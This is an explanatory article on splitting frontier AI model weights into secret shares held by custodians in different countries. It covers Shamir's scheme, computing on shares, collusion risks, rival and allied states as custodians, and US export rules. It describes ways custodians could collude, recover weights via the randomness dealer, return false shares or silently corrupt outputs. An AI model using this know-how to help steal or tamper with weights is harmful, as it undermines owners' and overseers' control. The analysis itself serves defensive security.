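# The rival-state dilemma in choosing foreign custodians for frontier AI weights

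## Weight shares, custodians and home governments

Frontier weights are the trained numerical parameters of one of the most capable AI models, kept secret by the model's owner, and are the part most worth stealing. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, the weights are essentially a single computer file, and obtaining it is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a slightly more cautious definition from RAND, a US research organisation, which says that only in some cases could a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

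An owner can protect a file of model weights by splitting it into shares, which reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined, and storing the shares in different countries. A custodian is the organisation that holds a share, together with the state whose law and force bind that organisation. The definition includes the state because even an honest vault operator will open the vault if a court or minister with power over it orders it to. The home government is the government with legal power over the owner of the weights, and the main example here is the United States. The home government may be able to collect enough shares simply by asking for them, and the states most likely to refuse are its rivals, where the owner is unwilling or not allowed to place a share.

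### How a secret splits into shares

The mathematics comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which addresses how to keep cryptographic keys safe. A key stored in one place can be lost in a single accident, but each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal it. Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks a line that starts at 7 and has a random slope, here 3, so that f(x) = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder. The first custodian gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets the value at x = 2, which is 13 and reduces to 2. The third gets the value at x = 3, which is 16 and reduces to 5. The owner then destroys the 7 and the slope.

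If the first two custodians meet, they see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, so the slope is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third custodians see the line go from 2 to 5, also a slope of 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The first and third see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so they also get a slope of 3 and the secret 7.

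The first custodian alone has only the 10. For every possible secret there is exactly one slope that would have produced it:

| Secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that gives 10 at x = 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The owner chose the slope at random from 0 to 10, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. More computing power would not help, because a single share contains no information about the secret.

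The number of shares needed to recover the secret is the threshold, two in this 2-of-3 scheme, and any set of custodians with enough shares is a quorum. For a higher threshold k, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to fix (a polynomial of degree k − 1). Shamir recommended 2k − 1 shares, and 2-of-3 is the smallest useful case. The owner can lose one share and still recover the secret, while a thief with one share learns nothing about it. A higher threshold makes it harder to gather enough shares but easier for custodians to block recovery by withholding theirs, and Shamir warned that this veto can paralyse a group. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda that suggested shared control over running an AI system, raises the same concern that holders might shut down their parts so often that the system becomes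 useless.

Shamir also showed that the owner can issue fresh shares of an unchanged secret by drawing a new line through the same starting point. Someone who takes one old share and a different new one then has points on two different lines, which don't reveal the secret. This protection depends on custodians deleting the old shares.

### Splitting the weights or splitting the key

A weight file is a very long number, and Shamir recommends breaking long secrets into blocks and sharing each block separately. Each share is about as large as its block, so every custodian has to store a file about as large as the model, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive.

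The cheaper method is to encrypt the weights and split only the key, a string of a few dozen bytes. The encrypted file can then be stored almost anywhere. Shamir had keys in mind for secret sharing, since encrypting a key only creates another key to protect. However, the file stays secret only if nobody breaks the cipher for as long as anyone keeps a copy, whereas a single share of the weights themselves stays useless forever. Once a quorum has rebuilt the key, anyone who records it can also open every copy of the encrypted file, even if the owner later issues new shares.

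The most concrete proposal for spreading weights across states comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought on how a coalition might build very advanced AI together. The project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each founding member, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them. A footnote in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method "or a similar method" but does not specify whether the weights or the key would be split.

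Model splitting, a different technique with a confusingly similar name, offers much weaker protection than the guarantee in the table above. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party an unencrypted subset of the model's parameters. Security then depends on how much training it would take to fill in the missing part. In the paper's tests on image recognition and game-playing, this depended more on the type and location of the missing parameters than on their number. That is an empirical finding about particular models.

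### Storing shares and computing on them

Storage custody means holding a share at rest. When someone wants to use the model, a quorum of custodians sends its shares (or its shares of the key) to one machine, which rebuilds the weights and runs them. Similarly, in Shamir's example, executives insert their cards into a cheque-signing device, which assembles a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. Signing a cheque takes only a moment, whereas a model that serves customers may stay assembled for months in the memory of many chips.

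In computing custody, each custodian holds a share of the weights and uses it in a joint computation that runs the model without assembling the full weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how a model's creator could split every parameter into shares and distribute them so that the model runs only when all the holders agree. The paper calls for demonstrations that this can work.

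Two custodians can add a weight and an input without seeing either. Suppose they again work modulo 11. The owner splits the weight, 7, into 10 and 8, which add up to 18 and so leave a remainder of 7. A user splits the input, 4, into 9 and 6. The first custodian receives 10 and 9, which add up to 19 and leave 8. The second receives 8 and 6, which add up to 14 and leave 3. Adding the two results gives 11, which leaves 0, the correct answer for 7 + 4 modulo 11.

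Multiplication needs some preparation. In *CrypTen* (2021), a framework for this kind of computing, a trusted third party deals out shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a × b (for example, 2, 5 and 10).

1. The custodians subtract their shares of a from their shares of the weight, and their shares of b from their shares of the input.
2. They pool the results. This reveals two differences, 7 − 2 = 5 and 4 − 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Since a and b are random and secret, the differences give nothing away.
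3. Each custodian uses the two public differences and its own shares of a, b and c to compute its part of c + 5b + 10a + (5 × 10).

The parts add up to 10 + 25 + 20 + 50 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, as does 7 × 4 = 28. The product exists only as two shares, ready for the next operation.

Running a neural network mostly means doing this an enormous number of times. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, report that graphics chips now handle the additions and multiplications well, and that most of the remaining overhead comes from rescaling numbers and from the functions between layers, which require comparisons on hidden values. At the end, the custodians send their shares of the output to the user, who adds them up.

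The dealer of the random numbers deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it can recover the weight together with any one custodian. The dealer knows a, and every custodian sees the difference between the weight and a, so adding the two gives the weight. If an owner spreads shares over several countries but leaves the dealer at home, the home government needs only one foreign custodian to recover the weight. In some protocols the custodians generate these numbers among themselves, which adds overhead.

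The main objection to computing custody is its slowness. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) kept both weights and prompts secret while running LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, but needed about five minutes for each token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a 500-token answer takes some 42 hours. The figure is old, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) still uses it for comparison. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight cryptographic protocols for running language models and found that only two had been demonstrated on models of 7 billion parameters or more. On much smaller networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) measured a slowdown of roughly 50 to 200 times on a laptop, which excludes the delay of sending messages between countries. Some faster systems also protect less. Ma and colleagues, for example,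 treat the weights as public by default and hide the user's input. Computing custody of a frontier model is therefore still a research prospect, and an owner choosing custodians today is choosing them for storage.

Secure enclaves are the practical alternative. An enclave is a protected region of a chip whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks that put its overhead below 7%. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model inside an enclave. The institute never saw the weights, Anthropic never saw the test questions, and either could refuse a computation. But an enclave holds the whole model in one place, under one state's jurisdiction. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries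 in Data Spaces* (Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues, 2024) points out that it also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer is subject to a government as well.

Under storage custody, the shares are recombined into the whole model wherever someone uses it. Usually that is the home country, where the owner has its data centres and staff. A home government that wants the weights can get them from the data centre without involving the foreign custodians. It can also take any other full copy at home, such as a backup or a file left over from training. Training produces the weights in one piece, so the owner has to split them and then delete every original, and outsiders can't easily check that it did. Storage custody therefore protects little from the home government except models that are out of use, such as those retired or withheld from release.

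Forethought's plan deals with running copies by putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States and giving all founding members kill switches for the data centres. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this".

### Whom the owner is guarding against

Whether a custodian's cooperation with the home government is a problem at all depends on the threat.

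Splitting the weights into shares works very well against a thief at the host, such as a corrupt employee of the storage company or a criminal who breaks into its servers. The thief gets one share and learns nothing from it. This protection is just as strong if the custodian would hand its share to Washington on request.

A foreign state is a far stronger opponent. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that securing weights against foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping such theft may be impossible without government help. Against this threat, the home government is the owner's ally, and custodians who cooperate with it are an advantage. The risk is that a custodian state might itself try to steal the model. An owner worried only about foreign theft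 has little reason to send shares abroad, because three well-guarded sites at home would force a spy to break into two of them.

An owner may instead want protection from its home government, fearing that the state will seize the model or force the company to hand it over for uses the company has refused. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says the US government may seek greater control over AI development as it comes to see the implications for national security, and notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. These are signs that the government may want more control, but they don't show that it has seized any models. Still, an owner with this fear needs a custodian that will refuse to hand over its share when the home government asks.

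When several states control a model together and want a check on one of them, cooperation with that state is a failure for the same reason. Forethought says its encryption scheme is meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as by taking full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded. Its draft treaty names nine founding members, so a two-thirds threshold means six. The United States would hold one part and need five more from Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. To block it, four of those eight states, all American allies, would have to refuse.

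### The non-collusion assumption

Secret sharing provably protects the weights only if fewer custodians than the threshold combine their shares. It therefore depends on the non-collusion assumption, which is that no quorum of custodians will combine shares without authority, whether by choice or under compulsion. Fabianek and colleagues write that the security of joint computation is "mainly governed by the non-collusion assumption", and that this makes the technology hard to deploy. Computing custody still depends on the assumption, since custodians who can compute on their shares can also pool them.

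If the owner alone can authorise recovery, the home government can order the owner to send the custodians a valid request. A scheme meant to resist the home government therefore needs custodians who will refuse the owner when it acts under orders, or rules that give the decision to someone else, as Forethought's two-thirds vote does.

Cryptographers mostly treat non-collusion as a matter of choosing separate organisations. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) describe a protocol that hides a simple kind of model from the two servers that run it. They suggest using "organizationally independent cloud providers (e.g., AWS and Azure)" and consider collusion between them unlikely in practice. That is sensible against a thief or a corrupt employee, but Amazon and Microsoft are both American companies, so the US government has legal power over both. If the owner of the weights fears that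 government, the custodians must be independent of it as well as of each other, which makes rival states look like the best candidates.

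## Why the least cooperative states are the ones owners reject

An owner that fears its home government needs custodians that will refuse to cooperate with that government, and states are most willing to refuse their enemies. Yet an American company is unlikely to leave part of its most valuable file in Beijing, even where export rules allow it. Some of the difficulty is that "non-cooperating" covers four kinds of behaviour, and the owner wants only three of them.

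### Four kinds of refusal

A non-cooperating custodian may do any of the following:

- refuse the home government, whose officials may ask through a court, a treaty or a quiet conversation between intelligence services;
- refuse the other custodians, when one of them suggests pooling shares without authority;
- refuse the owner, when the owner asks for the share under orders from the home government;
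- refuse to return the share at all, even to an owner who asks freely.

An ideal custodian would do everything on this list except keep the share from a free owner. Real custodians are likely to mix these habits in unhelpful ways. A storage company in a closely allied country may never consider pooling shares with another firm, but still open the vault as soon as its own police arrive with an American request. A rival government may turn the Americans away and then refuse the owner too, or it may refuse in public while secretly selling the share.

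The owner can deal with some of this through a contract that forbids pooling and sets terms for returning the share. But a contract can't override an order from the custodian's own government, so whether the home government gets the share depends more on the custodian's state than on the firm that runs the vault.

### The owner who asks under orders

A coerced request looks the same to a custodian as a free one. Both carry the right signature, and a government that can order an owner to ask for a share can also order it to deny being coerced. The owner and the custodian could agree in advance on a duress code, a phrase that looks like part of a normal request but means "refuse". This works only while officials don't know about the code and some employee is willing to defy the order by using it. The custodian can get better evidence only by asking someone the home government doesn't control.

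A dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests how the pressure might build. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 to open its technology to unrestricted military use by that Friday or risk losing its contract. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government direct private companies to meet national defence needs. In *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, Copp and Duncan quote a senior official who said the act would compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not". Experts told both outlets that using the act this way would be new or doubtful.

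Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* recounts that after Anthropic refused, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

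The dispute was over terms of use. The Pentagon already had the model on its classified networks and did not need to seize a copy, so the case is no precedent for taking weights. But it does show that compulsion can be hard to define. The company lost business, but no court ordered it to hand anything over. Suppose another owner gives in to a similar threat and asks its custodians for their shares. It has received no order, and managers often do things they dislike to keep a large customer. A custodian instructed to refuse "compelled" requests would have to decide from abroad how much pressure is too much, and the managers might not be free to explain themselves.

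The home government also has good reason to go through the owner first, because its power over the owner is much less open to dispute than its power over a foreign vault. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A government that wanted the shares could also start by giving an order to the owner.

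*Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) deals with a smaller version of the problem. In the inheritance scheme it examines, when enough witnesses report that a cryptocurrency owner has died, the owner's instructions are released. Because witnesses could falsely report a death, the paper's revised protocol stops the release unless people close to the owner confirm the death within a set time.

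An AI company could adopt a similar rule. Custodians would release shares only after a waiting period, say 30 days, and only if certain people outside the home country confirmed that the owner was acting freely. Such people are hard to find because they have to know the company well enough to notice coercion. That usually means they work for it, so the home government can put pressure on their employer. The rule can also prevent a free owner from getting its model back, if a confirmer dies, falls out with the company or doesn't answer. Custodians will turn away free owners more often if the test for coercion is stricter.

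### The argument for the dilemma

Suppose that the owner has settled on some such rule. It still has to choose the states, and the case that it can't choose well has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights stay secret from the home government only if every quorum includes at least one custodian that refuses that government.
2. The worse a state's relations with the home government, the likelier the state is to refuse it.
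3. The worse those relations, the likelier the state also is to withhold its share from the owner, trade it or exploit it.
4. So the most independent custodians are unacceptable to the owner, and the acceptable ones are less independent.

The opening premise follows from the mathematics of secret sharing, but one uncooperative custodian is not enough. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two shares are enough to rebuild the weights. If only one custodian refuses, the home government can get the shares it needs from the other two, so at least two must refuse. In general, a scheme with n shares and a threshold of k needs n − k + 1 refusals to prevent reconstruction. An owner who places one share in a rival state and the other two in states that would cooperate with the home government has given a rival a share without gaining any protection from that government.

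With the threshold raised to 3-of-3, a single refusal is enough to block access, but any one custodian can also lock the owner out for good.

Refusal isn't enough either, because the home government may steal a share or find a full copy that the owner forgot to delete. But the scheme certainly fails against that government if too few custodians refuse, so the owner needs a reason to expect refusals. Hostility is one possible reason. Cryptographers have suggested several others, and if those were good enough, an owner wouldn't need rival states.

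### Why cryptographers expect servers not to collude

Many protocols use two servers that must not collude. Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova (2011), in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*, developed definitions that allow for participants who are dishonest but don't collude. These definitions let a cryptographer prove what a protocol protects if the servers don't collude, but they give no reason to expect that the servers won't. Papers usually justify that assumption in a paragraph on the threat model.

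*P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for searching private documents, lists reasons parties might not collude, credited to Microsoft and to Kamara and colleagues. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or bad for business. Attackers who break into two systems separately may have no way to coordinate.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *MORSE* how the business and legal reasons work together. If one cloud company shows its shares to another, the second has evidence of a data leak, so it can invoke privacy law against the first and take over its customers. The second company would run the same risk if it went first, so neither has an incentive to start. Li and Zhang suggest deliberately adding such deterrents through game-theoretic mechanisms that help catch collusion.

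Other papers rely on different reasons for servers not to collude. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019), about records used to check that websites are genuine, relies on competitors such as Google and Symantec, who would lose a commercial advantage by sharing their data. It concedes that two non-colluding servers are "perhaps unrealistic in many domains". For *Crypte*, a system for publishing statistics on private data, Roy Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2020) propose sworn affidavits backed by legal consequences and public loss of face. They also give one of the two roles to a third party with no interest in the results. For physical enforcement, they suggest running that party's software inside a secure enclave or having a trusted mediator watch the messages between the servers.

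These are decent reasons to expect two companies to behave. Most of them get much weaker when the party collecting the shares is a government with power over both companies:

| Reason not to collude | Between two companies | When their own government demands both shares |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties | A company that leaks its share risks a fine or a lawsuit | The demand may be lawful, and obeying it may protect the company from penalties |
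| Commercial rivalry | Leaking helps a competitor | The government gets both shares and neither competitor learns anything |
| Evidence of wrongdoing | Each company can report the other | Each company deals only with the government, perhaps under a secrecy order |
| Reputation | Customers leave a company that leaks | Customers may never find out, or may excuse a company that had no choice |
| No interest in the secret | A neutral party has little to gain by colluding | A neutral party may comply just to avoid punishment |
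| Poor coordination | Separate thieves may never meet | One government sends both demands |

The deterrent in *MORSE* works only if a court will side with the company reporting the leak. If a government ordered the disclosure, the law there may favor it, or it may be able to change the law.

Placing the companies in different countries restores some of the protection. A custodian abroad that gave its share to American officials without following local procedures could break local law, and its own government might prosecute. But if that government wants to help the Americans, it can order the disclosure itself, and the custodian is in the same position as an American company.

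The location of the servers therefore matters far more here than in most published uses of these protocols. *SPIKE* (Birka, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system for matching kidney donors with patients, says that operators can place the two servers pragmatically, for example wherever the network is fastest, and adds that "of course" they must consider non-collusion. This is reasonable for hospitals that already trust each other, but most of the security of frontier weights comes from the choice of country.

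The risk of collusion grows the longer custodians serve. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* examines a scheme whose share-holders come from an open market and serve for decades. They can pool their shares without leaving a trace, and the paper cites research showing that people can arrange and pay for such collusion without having to trust each other. It concludes that the original scheme doesn't protect the secret from its own share-holders. The paper's revised protocol makes collusion less rewarding, because share-holders who pool everything they have get one value that is useless on its own.

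For model weights, this would mean keeping the encrypted file away from the custodians who hold shares of the key, so that a quorum could rebuild the key but would have nothing to decrypt. This offers little protection against the home government if the file is in a data centre at home, where officials can seize it. If the owner stores the file abroad instead, whoever stores it becomes another custodian, subject to its own government.

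Of the published reasons, commercial rivalry applies best to states. If Google won't help Symantec, then by the same logic China won't help the United States, and an owner should want custodians whose governments dislike its own. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use Google and Baidu, an American and a Chinese company, as an example of two parties with an equal interest in statistics they might compute together, but make no argument about the companies' governments. Courts can punish Google and Symantec for breaking an agreement, but no court has that power over the United States and China. An owner who relies on their rivalry is therefore counting on their motive not to cooperate, without a penalty for breaking the agreement.

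### The Clipper chip

In the 1990s the US government set up a scheme at the opposite extreme, with two custodians under the same authority. According to ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals, the White House announced a voluntary programme on 16 April 1993 to put an encryption chip called Clipper into telecommunications equipment. The encryption was strong, but the government kept a means of decrypting the communications. It split each chip's unique 80-bit key into two components. One component alone made decryption no easier, so this was in effect a 2-of-2 scheme. An agency with legal authority for a wiretap would obtain both components and recombine them.

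The programme had two custodians, which it called escrow agents: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. Both belong to the executive branch, which answers to the president. So do the Justice Department, which sponsored the programme, and the National Security Agency, which developed the system.

The split prevented a corrupt official at the Treasury from decrypting anyone's calls without an accomplice at Commerce. But it gave no protection against an executive branch determined to have both components. This was deliberate, because the designers wanted the government to be able to listen when it had legal authority.

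In testimony on the chip, Walker (1994) objected that the executive branch alone was deciding how to balance privacy against national security, and argued that only Congress could settle the matter. Officials did look into alternative escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, but any American organisation they picked would still have had to obey American law.

A company that splits its weights between two American cloud providers is better off than a Clipper user, since neither provider reports to the president and either can challenge an order in court. But both are still subject to the same legislature and courts. As Clipper shows, the number of custodians means little on its own, and the owner also has to consider who can give orders to all of them.

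### Whether enemies refuse more dependably than friends

If friendly custodians can be ordered to comply, hostile ones seem the obvious alternative. A rival state has little to lose by defying Washington and may welcome the chance. In 2013, for example, Russia gave asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret National Security Agency documents, even though the United States wanted him back.

Rivals also make deals with each other. In 1962, months before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union released Francis Gary Powers, the pilot of an American spy plane, in exchange for Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy in an American prison. The two countries made the exchange because each wanted the prisoner the other held.

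A share of a model suits this kind of bargaining even better than a prisoner does. A state with too few shares to reconstruct the model can't read what it holds, so its main options are to withhold it or sell it. The state can also keep a copy after the sale, which isn't possible with a prisoner. The home government will offer most when it wants the model most, which is when the owner needs the custodian to refuse. The owner won't take part in the negotiations and may not learn that they happened.

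Friendly states sometimes refuse an ally's requests. In 2018 the High Court in London blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man whom American prosecutors accused of hacking into government computers, even though Britain is one of Washington's closest allies. A court like this follows rules that the owner's lawyers can read in advance, and ministers can't simply set aside its judgment to please an ally. In a state where leaders decide such matters at their own discretion, they can reverse a refusal whenever it suits them.

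Strong courts do not guarantee refusal, though. Where a treaty or statute provides for legal assistance, a court that would block an improper request will also enforce a proper one, and the owner's lawyers can predict both outcomes. A friendly government may also bypass its courts by using intelligence channels, or it may ask parliament for a new law.

Snowden, Powers and Love were people, and states may treat data quite differently, so these cases prove little about model weights. They do suggest that hostility between states is a good predictor of refusal for routine requests, which a rival has no reason to grant, but a poor one for the rare request that comes with a large offer. For an owner worried about the rare request, who makes the decision in the custodian state and what rules bind them matter more than hostility.

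### What a rival can do with one share

Mathematically, a rival might seem to be a safe custodian, because it can't read the single share it holds.

But a rival that already holds one of the three shares needs to steal only one more, instead of two. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has an independent 10% chance of losing its share to the rival's spies. The rival's chance of getting at least two shares is then 2.8% if it starts with none and 19%, almost seven times as high, if it starts with one.

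The 10% figure may be too favourable to the owner. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 personnel, who can hack a project, recruit its staff, tamper with its hardware and study its power consumption in a single operation lasting years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and adds that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage.

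A rival wants the weights more when its own models are weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The assessors ran the American models without their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. With a gap of that size, a Chinese agency would still gain a good deal from a stolen American model, though less than when the gap was wider.

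If relations break down, the owner can partly protect itself by issuing new shares of the same secret to the other custodians and having them delete their old ones. The rival's share can't be combined with the new shares. This works only if the owner can recover the secret without the rival, as it can in a 2-of-3 scheme but not in a 3-of-3. The owner also has to act before the rival steals another custodian's old share, and such thefts often go unnoticed.

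If a rival's share is necessary for recovery, the rival can keep the model from its owner by withholding that share, without stealing anything else. In a 2-of-3 scheme the owner can recover the model without the rival's share, but needs both of the others, so if a fire or an uncooperative court made either one unavailable, the owner would lose the model permanently.

A false share is harder to detect than a withheld one. In the earlier example, the secret is 7 and the shares are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. Suppose the third custodian returns 6 instead of 5. An owner who combines it with the first share gets a line with a slope of 9 and a secret of 1, and has no sign that the answer is wrong. If the owner collects all three shares, the different pairs give 7, 5 and 1, which shows that somebody cheated but not who. A rival can therefore spoil the recovery while appearing to cooperate, unless the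 owner has kept a fingerprint of the original file (a short string computed from it, which almost certainly changes if the file does). With the fingerprint, the owner can test each answer and find the right one.

Computing custody gives the rival still more opportunities. Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest participants, who follow the protocol while trying to learn what they can, from malicious ones, who may deviate from it in any way. Many of the faster protocols protect only against semi-honest participants. Birka and colleagues accept this for kidney matching because people generally trust hospitals, and because protection against malicious participants makes the computation much less efficient. An owner can't assume that a hostile government will follow the protocol.

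A custodian can corrupt an answer by changing a single number. In the earlier example of adding 7 and 4 modulo 11, the two custodians ended up with 8 and 3, which add up to 11 and give the correct answer, 0. If the second custodian reports 4 instead of 3, the user gets 1 and can't tell that it is wrong. In a language model, a custodian that changes values like this could make answers worse, perhaps only for certain users. Li and Zhang suggest a defence that they leave for future work, in which all the servers have to take part in a proof that the computation was correct. The servers then can't alter the output undetected even if they all collude, but colluding custodians could still read the weights.

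So a single share does not let its holder read the secret, but it carries nearly every other risk. Bad relations increase some of these risks more than others. A hostile government has a stronger motive than a friendly one to withhold a share or corrupt a computation, since hurting an American company may be a gain in itself. Its motive to steal the model is less distinctive, because friendly states also want powerful models and have intelligence services that could try to steal them.

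### Whether there is an acceptable middle

A state might be willing to refuse Washington without being likely to cheat the owner. The conclusion that independent custodians are unacceptable overlooks this because it assumes that a custodian's behavior depends only on how friendly it is to Washington. Even if less friendly states tend to show both more refusal and more bad faith, a particular state may not show both equally. It might refuse Washington more often than its good relations would suggest because it has independent courts, restrictive laws on foreign requests or a profitable reputation for guarding other people's property, none of which gives it a reason to cheat the owner.

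How willing a custodian must be to refuse American requests depends on what the owner fears. A friendly state with good courts may be enough if the owner fears officials who go beyond the law, because those courts can insist on proper procedure. But an owner that fears a law passed by Congress and upheld by American judges needs a custodian that will refuse even a proper request, and far fewer friendly states will do that. The Anthropic case shows how the first threat can become the second. The blacklisting began as a contested executive act, and within months a divided federal appeals court had upheld it.

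The home government's export rules determine where the weights may go, so an owner has fewer options between ally and rival than there appear to be. The government is likely to approve states that it expects to help it, and an owner choosing from the approved list may therefore be choosing among the states least likely to refuse its requests.

The other pressure is dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a producer can cut off access within days, even to allies. A middle power that refused to give up a share could lose the models its ministries and hospitals rely on. China has much less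 to fear from that threat because it has its own models.

The same episode may have pushed some friendly governments the other way. A state that lost access without warning has a new reason to want bargaining power, and a share of an American model would provide it. That could make the state more willing to stand up to Washington, but also slower to return the share when the owner asks for it, which is a milder form of the problem with rivals.

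### The dilemma for a Chinese owner

The argument also applies to owners outside the United States. Suppose a Chinese company keeps its best model secret and fears that Beijing will take it over. The state most likely to refuse Beijing is the United States, which also has the intelligence services and the motive to try to obtain a second share. Beijing would probably object to a share in Virginia much as Washington would object to one in Shanghai. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that both governments have shown the legal power and political will to decide which other countries may use their companies' systems.

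The mirrored case differs in one important way, which is that the rival state has independent courts. A Chinese owner might therefore hope for a fair hearing if an American custodian kept its share, but it would be unwise to count on a favorable outcome. In 2022 the United States and its allies used published legal measures to freeze the reserves that Russia's central bank held with them, which shows that a state can follow its own rules and still withhold a rival's property. The US government has also threatened one of its own leading AI companies with compulsion, and a Chinese owner could hardly expect gentler treatment.

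American allies such as Britain and Japan pose different risks to American and Chinese owners. They are friendly to an American owner but may give in to Washington. They are likely to refuse Beijing, as a Chinese owner would want, but may pass what they hold to the United States. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a Chinese company that placed one share in Britain and another in Japan might have given the United States a quorum. The company therefore has to count custodians that cooperate with the same foreign power as one.

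The problem arises for fewer Chinese models, because a company that publishes its weights has no secret to split. Woodward and Rogoyski name Moonshot and Alibaba among the Chinese companies that now lead in open models, and Moonshot scheduled Kimi K3 for full release within two weeks of announcing it. For models kept secret, a Chinese owner would look for custodians outside the United States and its close allies, just as an American owner would look outside China. Both would be left with much the same states, and each of those states would have to refuse two large powers.

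## What US export law says about sending weights or shares abroad

An American owner that wants to place a share abroad must follow the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Storing encrypted data in most countries does not count as an export, and since November 2026 the regulations have not specifically controlled model weights. The firmest restrictions are on the chips that computing custody needs.

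### The exclusion for encrypted storage

An export normally means sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Section 734.18(a)(5) makes an exception for encrypted data. In BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood on 7 April 2026, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold:

1. The technology or software is unclassified.
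2. The owner secures it with end-to-end encryption.
3. The encryption meets a federal standard (FIPS 140-2 or its successors) and comes with proper key management, or the owner uses equally effective cryptographic means.
4. The owner does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country.

Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a TechCrunch count cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An older version of the exclusion named Russia separately. The May 2024 amendment removed that mention, but Russia is still excluded because it is in D:5. BIS amended other sections of the same part in November 2026, and its summary in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions no change to this section.

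The D:5 condition, as written, depends on where the data is stored, not who owns the data centre, so a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt meets it and an American company's data centre in Shanghai doesn't. A vault in Macau also seems to meet it, because BIS's chip rules name Macau separately from D:5. A vault in Hong Kong fails it, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. It would be rash to base a custody plan on Macau's apparent exception.

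The regulations define end-to-end encryption as keeping data encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, where "the means of decryption are not provided to any third party". The sender and the recipient may be the same person. A company can therefore encrypt its weights in California, store the file with a Swiss firm and keep the key. Under the regulations, being able to access encrypted data does not count as a release of it, so it would not matter if the Swiss firm employed a Chinese citizen.

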